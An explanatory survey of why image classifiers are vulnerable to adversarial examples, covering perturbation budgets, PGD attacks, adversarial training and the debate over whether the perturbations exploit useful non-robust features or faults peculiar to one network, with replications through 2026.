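# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples: non-robust features, scarce data, overfitting and other faults

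## Adversarial examples, and what "bug" and "feature" mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after altering correctly classified photographs so that the network labelled them all "ostrich". The altered photographs looked the same as the originals. They tried several networks and found such an alteration for every image they tested.

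Later networks are far more accurate but have the same weakness, and researchers still disagree about its cause. One influential explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input. Other explanations attribute the weakness to the trained network itself, the amount or quality of its training data, or the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

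### Inputs, norms and budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and airplane. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these numbers from the range 0–255 to 0–1.

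Take an input x with true label y that f classifies correctly. An adversarial example is an x′ that meets two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In a targeted attack the second condition is stricter: f(x′) must equal a label the attacker picked in advance. The definition assumes that a change of size ε does not change the true label. This assumption rests on human judgement, and it is safe for small budgets but doubtful for large ones.

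The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Two norms are most common in the literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, all 3,072 values may change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its range or every value by about 2.3 brightness steps.

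Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times an L2 budget of 0.5. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), a paper on faster robust training, still uses the conventional 8/255 budget for CIFAR-10.

### How tiny changes add up: a linear classifier

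Suppose a linear classifier separates cats from dogs in pictures of this size. It multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that one photograph of a cat scores +0.60.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or roughly 0.0003, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by 0.96, assuming that no value reaches the end of its range. The cat now scores −0.36, so the classifier outputs "dog".

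*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a general rule that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can move by ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change allowed to each input. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. With 100 inputs instead of 3,072, the same attack would move the score by only 0.03. Random noise does far less damage than a chosen perturbation because its changes mostly cancel out. With 3,072 inputs, randomly raising or lowering each one by 8/255 would typically move the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attack would.

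The effect is easy to produce on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The worst perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. This ε is much larger than 8/255, but the images are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them.

But high dimension alone does not guarantee the result. The smallest L-infinity change that flips the cat in the example is its score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.60/30.72, or about five brightness steps. A cat that scored 3.0 would need 25 steps and would survive the attack. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the matching condition for L2, which is that a small perturbation suffices when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. This fits the observation in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial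 Examples* (2020) that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples. The arithmetic also does not explain why the weights have the values they do. They might record thousands of faint but real differences between cats and dogs, or accidents of the training set, and the sum would be the same in both cases.

### Projected gradient descent

A deep network is not linear, so an attacker cannot work out the best perturbation directly from its weights. Attackers usually use the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether to increase or decrease each of the 3,072 input values slightly to raise the loss.

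Goodfellow and colleagues took one full-sized step in that direction, a procedure they named the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and has become the standard attack, largely through the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps, the settings of Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, it runs as follows:

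1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values.
3. Move every value by 2/255, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and any value outside the range 0–1 back to the nearer end.
5. Return to step 2 with the new image, until ten steps are complete.

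In symbols, with step size α and with Π for the projection, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

If PGD starts from the original image, a value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit after four steps. The remaining steps matter because the loss surface is curved, so a change that raised the loss at first may lower it later, and PGD can then reverse that change. In a targeted attack, PGD lowers the loss on the chosen wrong label. With an L2 budget, it rescales each step to a fixed length and shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

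PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so when it fails on an image, an adversarial example may still lie within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

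### Robust accuracy, adversarial training and transfer

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is close to zero for a network with standard training, which uses only unaltered examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained one that classified 95.25% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under PGD, its accuracy fell to 4.49% at an L2 budget of 0.25 and to 0.0% at 0.5.

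A network's measured accuracy depends as much on the attack as on the budget. One network that Mądry and colleagues tested at 8/255 scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Any such figure is an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. Researchers therefore now mostly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, but even these results can overstate a network's accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists one CIFAR-10 network at 75.28% under AutoAttack and at 73.10% under the strongest attack known.

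The network that scored 45.8% came from adversarial training, the main method for making networks robust. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a nested problem in which the trainer seeks the weights that minimise the average loss, while an attacker picks the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss on each training input. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats with new perturbations.

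The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Their network scored 87.3% on them, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. Larger networks and more data have since narrowed the gap. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, whose training included 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, but it is exceptional. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's robust CIFAR-10 networks at this budget with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary images.

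An adversarial example transfers when it also fools another, separately trained network. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this at the outset. In one of their tests, a small network for handwritten digits misclassified 20.3% of the images they perturbed to fool a larger one, but none of the images to which they added random noise of greater average size. They also found transfer between networks whose training sets had no images in common. Transferred attacks are weaker than direct ones, but they suggest that both networks use the same pattern in the data, since a quirk of one network's weights should not carry over to a network with different weights. However, two networks with the same design and similar training could also share a fault.

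### Two worlds

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced the comments. Much of the exchange was about the difference between two possible worlds.

In World 1, adversarial examples exploit quirks of the model that carry no information about real data. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that gives a large weight to a quantity unrelated to the true classes of natural images. A small change to that quantity flips the output, but a second classifier trained on the changed images would learn nothing useful about real ones. Szegedy and colleagues similarly described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits.

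In World 2, adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict labels. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a network classify a photo of a dog as an airplane. Airplanes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack may make the photo slightly bluer. Blueness is real evidence for "airplane", and a network that uses it gains accuracy on ordinary photos.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of blueness. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature g is useful if y · g(x) is positive on average over the data. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker perturbs each input, within a fixed budget, to make y · g(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails under attack. For example, if a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it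 by 0.1, it is robust. A fainter feature, equal to +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, separates ordinary pictures just as well, but the same attacker can reverse its sign. Standard training rewards a feature only for predicting the label, so it does not penalize the network for using the fainter one.

Nakkiran objected that the definition is too loose. For every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all real data, so every dataset would have non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their formal definition does not fully capture the intuition. They relied more on their experiments, in which networks trained on adversarial examples with seemingly wrong labels learned to classify ordinary photographs.

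Both worlds can hold at once, and Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that hardly ever transfer, concluded that they do. He also concluded that the kind an attacker finds depends on the search method. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. A single perturbation may combine a faint blue tint with a push into a blind spot, so Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that the two kinds form a continuous spectrum.

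### What counts as a bug

Here, a "bug" usually means a fault of the trained model that reflects no useful pattern in the data. It can arise even when the code contains no mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues count overfitting (fitting accidents of the training set that do not recur in new data), scarce data and the effects of high dimension as bugs. Crawford and colleagues use "adversarial bugs" more narrowly, for blind spots of one set of weights. A fault that many networks acquire from the same mislabelled images is therefore a bug in the broad sense but may not be one in the narrow sense.

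High dimension doesn't fit that description well. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a simple synthetic dataset and proved a bound that relates a classifier's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point. The bound holds for every model, so any classifier with some test error on that dataset misclassifies points close to typical inputs. The closeness of these errors looks more like a property of the task than a defect of one network.

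### Cause, cure and possibility

People arguing about bugs and features often conflate what causes a given adversarial example, what would remove it, and whether a robust classifier exists at all. Adversarial training penalises any perturbation that raises the loss, whether it works through a blue tint or a blind spot, so its success doesn't show which of them was the cause. Removing one cause also doesn't guarantee robustness. A classifier cured of overfitting would still use the blue tint, because the tint predicts labels in new photographs too, and Engstrom and colleagues base their main thesis on this point.

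Whether a robust classifier exists depends on the data and on how much an attacker may change each input. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier can withstand. For smaller changes, Goodfellow and colleagues note that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists perturbation, though training may never find it. Ilyas and colleagues describe such a problem, a toy one for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

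## The case for non-robust features as the cause

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they are sensitive to patterns that generalise to new data. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour a cat's tail or ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. Relying on the texture seems strange only because people cannot see it. On this view, the vulnerability depends partly on people, who chose the measure by which a perturbation counts as small.

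Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, because networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of photograph are likely to pick up the same faint textures.

### Useful features and robustly useful features

The full definitions, again for two classes y = +1 and y = −1, add a common scale and thresholds to the informal ones above. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature g so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

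E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over the data distribution. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · g(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but no γ ≥ 0 satisfies the condition under attack.

The scaling makes strong and faint features comparable. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the strong feature is ±1, the faint one is ±0.05, and an attacker can shift either by 0.1. Scaling multiplies the faint feature by 20, so it also becomes ±1, but the attacker can now shift it by 2. Without an attack, both features have a usefulness of 1. Under attack, the strong feature's usefulness falls to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the faint one's falls to 1 − 2 = −1.

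A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the values in the last layer before the output. The simplest training loss is minus the average of y, the correct label, times the total. Using the faint feature lowers this loss just as much as using the strong one, but in adversarial training, relying on the faint feature can increase the loss.

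In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Goh split the pictures into their main patterns of variation and measured how useful and how robust each pattern was. No single pattern was both useful and fragile, since the fine-grained ones were less robust but also less useful. But adding up many weak, fragile patterns, each with the sign that agrees with the label, produced a feature that was both useful and fragile. Thousands of tiny changes add up in the same way in a linear classifier.

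### Vulnerability without any fault

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple problem in which a classifier is vulnerable although nothing has gone wrong in training. The two classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of points with means μ and −μ. They share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier classifies a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates vary independently, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

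Suppose that each input has a coarse coordinate, which averages ±1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a fine coordinate, which averages ±0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The coarse coordinate alone gives the right class 84% of the time, and the fine one alone almost always does. A classifier that weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance gives the coarse one a weight of 1/1² = 1 and the fine one a weight of 0.05/0.01² = 500. A typical input from the positive class then scores 1 × 1 + 500 × 0.05 = 26. An attacker who lowers the fine coordinate by 0.1 reduces the score by 50, to −24, which changes the predicted class. A classifier that ignored the fine coordinate would be wrong on 16% of ordinary inputs, but on only 18% of inputs under an attack of the same size.

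The accurate classifier in this example uses the true distribution, so neither overfitting nor scarce data can explain its failure. It fails because distance relative to the spread of the data differs from distance in the attacker's norm. A shift of 0.1 in the fine coordinate is ten standard deviations of the data but is small in the attacker's norm. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the loss an attacker can add depends on this mismatch and, for a given total variance, is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction. They also proved that adversarial training learns a blend of the two measures. In effect, it treats each coordinate as noisier than it is, which reduces the weight on the fine coordinate most.

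The proof establishes that the mechanism is possible. To find out whether it operates in photographs, they built four altered training sets.

### Filtering the non-robust features out

The robust dataset is an attempt to keep only the features that a robust network uses. Its construction for CIFAR-10 was as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
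3. Alter the starting image over 1,000 gradient steps until its last-layer features in the robust network are close to those of x.
4. Store the altered image with the label y.

The starting image has to be random. Features that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in that image, so they should have no relation to y.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a non-robust dataset in the same way, but matched the features of a network with standard training. The images in this dataset still look mostly like the images they started from, so most of them seem mislabeled. Ilyas and colleagues then used standard training to train a new network on each dataset, and tested each network on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

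| How the network was trained | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

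Standard training on the robust dataset gave ten times the usual robust accuracy at the smaller budget, even though it used no adversarial examples. The training still involved stochastic gradient descent, batch normalisation (a rescaling step inside the network), the ResNet architecture and an excess of parameters, all of which Engstrom and colleagues list as possible causes of vulnerability. The result therefore rules out any claim that a common ingredient of training makes networks vulnerable whatever the data.

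The non-robust dataset rules out the possibility that rewriting the images itself makes a network robust, because both datasets were rewritten in the same way and differed only in the choice of features. A network trained on it reached 87.68% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a network can do well on them after training on images that mostly seem mislabelled. Other architectures gave the same results, so the altered images don't simply encode the weights of the network used to make them.

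A weak attack could have inflated the robust accuracy figures, so Ilyas and colleagues also tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps and a second attack loss. Accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget fell by no more than two percentage points.

Still, the robustness is only partial. At a budget of 0.5, training on the robust dataset gave 21.85% robust accuracy, against 70.90% for adversarial training. Part of the shortfall is ordinary failure to generalise. In one version of the experiment, robust accuracy at 0.25 was 77.33% on the rewritten training images, 62.49% on new images rewritten in the same way and 48.27% on the original test images. Crawford and colleagues found a wider gap at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with 2.0% for the robust dataset and 61.6% for adversarial training. This makes it doubtful that the filtering removes all non-robust features. The experiment shows that the data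 affect vulnerability, but not that non-robust features account for all of it.

### Learning real classes from wrong labels

For the other two training sets, Ilyas and colleagues instead tried to leave non-robust features as the only helpful signal. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and picked a target class for each image, which was wrong for most images in one set and all images in the other. They then perturbed each image with 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network output the target class, and labeled the perturbed image with that class. To a person, the result looks like the original photographs with incorrect labels.

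In the random-label set, the target class is chosen at random. In the shifted-label set, it is always the next class in the list, so every perturbed cat is labeled "deer" and every perturbed dog is labeled "frog".

A new network trained on the random-label set gave 63.3% of the original test images their true labels, and one trained on the shifted-label set did so for 43.7%. Guessing would get 10% right. The effect was larger on Restricted ImageNet, a set of bigger photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, where the networks scored 87.9% and 64.4%. To guard against accidental tuning to the test images, Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had collected later. The scores were 55% and 44%.

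These scores would be very hard to explain in World 1, where the perturbations contain only quirks of the first network. PGD would turn a dog into a "cat" by raising some quantity q that is no higher in real cats than in real dogs. A second network would learn that a high q means "cat", but on real photographs that rule would do no better than guessing. To score 63.3%, the second network must have found something in the perturbations that real members of each class also have.

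The shifted-label set is a harsher test because its visible content is misleading, not just uninformative. Everything that looks like a cat has the label "deer". If the perturbations contained only quirks, a network trained on this set would learn to classify real cats as deer and score close to 0%, far below guessing. Instead, it scored 43.7% on the true labels and only 16.2% when Ilyas and colleagues marked it against the shifted ones, so the faint perturbations influenced it more than the visible content did.

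They also repeated the procedure with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. The new network matched the true labels on 5.8% of test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%. So the new network learned the true classes only when the perturbations came from a network that was vulnerable to adversarial examples. Similarly, when Nakkiran designed perturbations not to transfer between networks, a new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from them.

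Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the true classes best from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. This is expected if transfer depends on shared non-robust features, though five architectures are a small sample.

### Replications from 2019 to 2026

The editors of the Distill discussion reported no failed replications. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Goh and Nakkiran, who were both initially sceptical, each reimplemented the experiments with relabelled images. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 in January 2026 and got a test accuracy of 62.0% with the random-label set (originally 63.3%) and 33.4% with the shifted-label set (originally 43.7%).

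The random-label result has barely changed in seven years, but the shifted-label result varies more. In Nakkiran's version, accuracy on the true labels was 33.2% with L2 perturbations and 23.7% with L-infinity ones. In the L-infinity case, the network agreed with the shifted labels more often, 40.4% of the time. Even so, 23.7% is far above what visible content alone would give, so perturbations from standard attacks do contain information about real classes. Whether a network relies more on that information or on the visible content seems to depend on the details of the attack.

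The finding also holds for medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, applied the random-label procedure to five sets of small medical images, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They reported balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. A network trained only on perturbed and relabelled tissue slides reached 59.24% on ordinary slides, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, the figure was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained on the other three sets also scored well above chance.

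### Do robust cues leak into the perturbations?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a network might learn from the random-label set without using any non-robust features. The strong feature from the earlier example is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Before the attack, it is useless for predicting the random labels, because half of the images labelled "cat" have the value +1 and half have −1. An attack towards "cat" raises the value to 1.1 or −0.9, and an attack towards "dog" lowers it to 0.9 or −1.1, so images labelled "cat" now have a slightly higher value on average. The attack has leaked a little information about a robust feature into the labels, and a network can learn from it that higher values mean "cat". This rule works perfectly on real photographs.

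To measure the leakage, Goh took the ten features of a provably robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10 and trained a linear classifier on the random-label set using only those features. It classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Goh concluded that robust features explain at least 23.5 points out of 88. The 88 matches the Restricted ImageNet result, however, and the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the share could be larger than Goh's comparison implies. But guessing alone would supply 10 of the 23.5 points. The test gives a lower bound because a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can.

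When Ilyas and colleagues made the random-label set with an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on it still reached 25.2% accuracy on the true labels, which is consistent with leakage. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so robust cues may also account for some of the accuracy they measured.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage happens and said it was one reason for building the shifted-label set. In that set, every cat is labeled "deer", so the strong feature starts out strongly associated with the wrong label. An attack can move the feature from 1 to 0.9 but can't reverse it, so a network that relies on it will misclassify real cats. Goh's test supports this. On the shifted-label set, the ten robust features gave 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, and Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there. The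 shifted-label results, from 23.7% to 43.7% on CIFAR-10, are therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher random-label results.

### Is it only distillation?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a different reading, in which the perturbations are not needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for just two passes through the data, ran it on the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace described this as distillation, the transfer of one network's learned behaviour to another through its outputs. The labels carried information about the first network because it had generated them.

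Wallace used a network that classifies handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might get the label "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels, classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying features from one network to another was what they had meant. If the first network's adversarial examples worked only through useless features, the second network could copy only useless features and would fail on real photographs. They explained Wallace's result in the same way. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green, and a new network that learns "green means frog" from this mistake will label many real frogs correctly.

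The reply is convincing about the relabelled sets, but Wallace's experiments limit what one can infer from them. A network can learn real classes from wrong labels through visible features such as a green background, so success with wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that the network used non-robust features. That conclusion requires the shifted-label design, in which visible content points to the wrong class, and a test on new images. Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, fitted a small network to them and trained a second network on the first one's adversarial examples. The second network recovered 23 of the 32 original labels, although there was no real pattern to find. It had copied what the first network memorised, which only a test on new data could have revealed.

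### Useful on average

By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a feature need only predict the label on average for data like the training set. Mouton and colleagues found that this usefulness disappears quickly when the images change. On tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%, as expected if it discards useful features. But on test images damaged by blurring, noise and similar changes, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78%, compared with 24.89% for the network with standard training.

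Non-robust features may also mislead networks on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. Only the standard network classified 5,002 of them correctly, and only the adversarially trained one classified another 2,140 correctly. When fine detail was removed from those 2,140 images, the standard network classified up to 31.8% of them correctly, and the paper concludes that the fine detail had been misleading it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the standard network had originally misclassified all 2,140 images, so any change to them could only raise its accuracy. The conclusion is still compatible with the theory, since a feature that predicts the right class on average will point to the wrong one in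 some images.

### How much the authors claim

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) calls adversarial vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise. In the later discussion, Engstrom and colleagues settled on the weaker claim that vulnerability *can* arise from reversing useful features. They also listed two claims they had not meant to make.

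"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that non-robust features cause adversarial examples, but it does not claim that bugs cannot cause them too. Ilyas et al. noted that earlier theoretical work had already proved that overfitting and high dimension can.

The dataset may not be the only cause of a network's vulnerability. A dataset may contain a useful non-robust feature that a given network never learns, and some of these features may be learnable only by certain architectures. The robust dataset shows that changing the data can change a network's vulnerability, but the architecture and the training method could matter too.

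Some commentators go further and say that adversarial examples are definitively features. Their best argument is that standard attacks produce informative perturbations by default, whereas Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack's objective to remove the information. This is good evidence about what PGD tends to find, but it doesn't justify "definitively". Each relabelled CIFAR-10 set contains up to 50,000 perturbed images, so a network could learn the real classes from it even if many of the perturbations were uninformative.

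## The case for faults peculiar to one trained network

The relabelling experiments show that PGD puts useful patterns into the images it alters, but they don't show that an attacker needs those patterns. To test whether they are necessary, Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but no other network trained for the same task, and found them for almost every image. Every network can learn a faint texture that predicts "airplane", so a perturbation that works on only one of them probably exploits something in that network's weights.

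### The ensemble attack

Nakkiran pictures the gradient that PGD follows as having two parts. One part moves the image towards real members of the target class, for instance by making a photo of a dog slightly bluer when the target class is "airplane". The other part moves it away from natural photographs, in a direction that depends on the particular network. PGD follows both parts, so the photo becomes bluer even if the attack would succeed without that change.

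To suppress the first part, Nakkiran trained an ensemble of ten more networks on CIFAR-10. They had the same design as the network under attack, a ResNet18, but different random starting weights. Call the attacked network f and the others f₁ to f₁₀. For an image x with true label y and a target class c, the attacker looks for a perturbation that lowers

L(f, x, c) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

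The first term is the ordinary loss for a targeted attack on f. The second term falls as the ten other networks assign higher probability to the true label. Everything else works as in PGD.

A small calculation shows what the second term does. Suppose every network outputs "airplane" when a score is above zero and "dog" when it is below, and one photo of a dog scores −2 in all of them. Within the budget, the attacker can both make the photo bluer, which adds up to 3 points in every network, and exploit a quirk of f, which adds up to 3 points in f alone. PGD does both, raising the score to +4 in f and +1 in the other networks. They all output "airplane", so the example transfers.

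Under the ensemble objective, more blue lowers the first term but raises the second. With the standard loss for two classes, the sum is lowest when the attacker uses the whole quirk and only 0.5 points of blue. The score is then +1.5 in f and −1.5 in the others, so only f outputs "airplane". A little blue remains because the other networks start out confident that the photo shows a dog, so a slight tint hardly raises their loss. Nakkiran mentions a variant that subtracts the ensemble's gradient towards the target class, which in this example would cancel the blue from the first step on. This variant works well for small budgets, but the version above is easier to optimise for larger ones.

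The second term does not distinguish useful patterns from shared faults. If all eleven networks had picked up the same fault from their common design or training images, the attack would avoid that fault too. The attack therefore isolates bugs only in the narrow sense of faults peculiar to one network.

Nakkiran then tested the adversarial examples on newly trained ResNet18s not used in the attack, and counted a transfer only when the new network output the same target class. L-infinity perturbations were limited to the usual 8/255, and L2 perturbations to 2.5, five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used for their relabelled sets.

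| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Ensemble attack, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Ensemble attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attacker optimised the examples to fail on the ten ensemble networks, but they also failed to fool networks the attacker had never used, so ten networks were evidently enough to represent most of what networks of this design have in common. Giving up the shared patterns lowered the attacker's success rate by only about one percentage point, which means that this network had a fault of its own within 8/255 of nearly every image.

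### Training on images that contain only bugs

A perturbation that fails to transfer could still contain a useful pattern, if f learned one that the other networks missed. Nakkiran checked this by repeating the shifted-label experiment, in which every perturbed cat image gets the label "deer" and a new network trains on these images. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images, first against their true labels and then against the shifted ones.

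| Attack used to make the training images | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ensemble attack, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the ensemble attack, the network learned what a person would learn from these images, that things which look like cats have the label "deer". It gave the shifted label to 75.9% of the test images. If its other answers had been spread evenly over the remaining nine classes, 2.7% of the images would have received their true label by accident, which is close to the observed 2.5%.

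In this design, however, the visible content predicts the shifted label so well that a new network might have ignored a faint useful pattern in the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment in 2026 and added a version with random target classes, where the visible content does not help predict the label. A network trained on those images reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, while ordinary PGD gave 62.0%. In the shifted-label version, accuracy was 7.8%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary PGD.

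The random-label result is the stronger evidence of the two. The network had nothing better to learn from than the perturbations and still ended up near chance, so they probably contained almost nothing useful to that kind of network. The small excess over 10% may be noise or a trace of useful patterns. Crawford and colleagues warn that the ensemble objective may not remove such patterns completely, just as half a point of blue remains in the calculation above.

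### Small changes to the picture undo most of them

Crawford and colleagues also found a difference that does not involve training a new network. Image networks are commonly trained with augmentation, which means applying random changes to each training image, in this case horizontal flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and slight shifts in colour. Training this way strongly favours patterns that survive such changes, because a flipped image of a cat is still labelled as a cat. If a perturbation works by adding a pattern of this kind, it should survive the changes too.

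Both attacks targeted a ResNet50 with a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps. After the training augmentations were applied to the adversarial examples, 95.1% of those from ordinary PGD kept the target label and 4.5% returned to the true one. Of those from the ensemble attack, only 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% returned to the true one. The ensemble attack had worked before the augmentations, when the network assigned the target label to 98.1% of its examples.

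The large contrast suggests that the ensemble attack exploits a different weakness from ordinary PGD. But two features of the test make the two kinds of adversarial example look more distinct than they are. First, the ensemble objective preserves the evidence for the true class, so the network is likely to return to the right answer when a small rotation disrupts the quirk. Second, an ordinary PGD example may contain a quirk as well as a useful pattern, and if the augmentation destroys the quirk, the pattern can maintain the target label on its own. The 95.1% therefore shows that the useful patterns in most PGD examples were enough to keep the target label at this budget, not that the examples contained no quirks.

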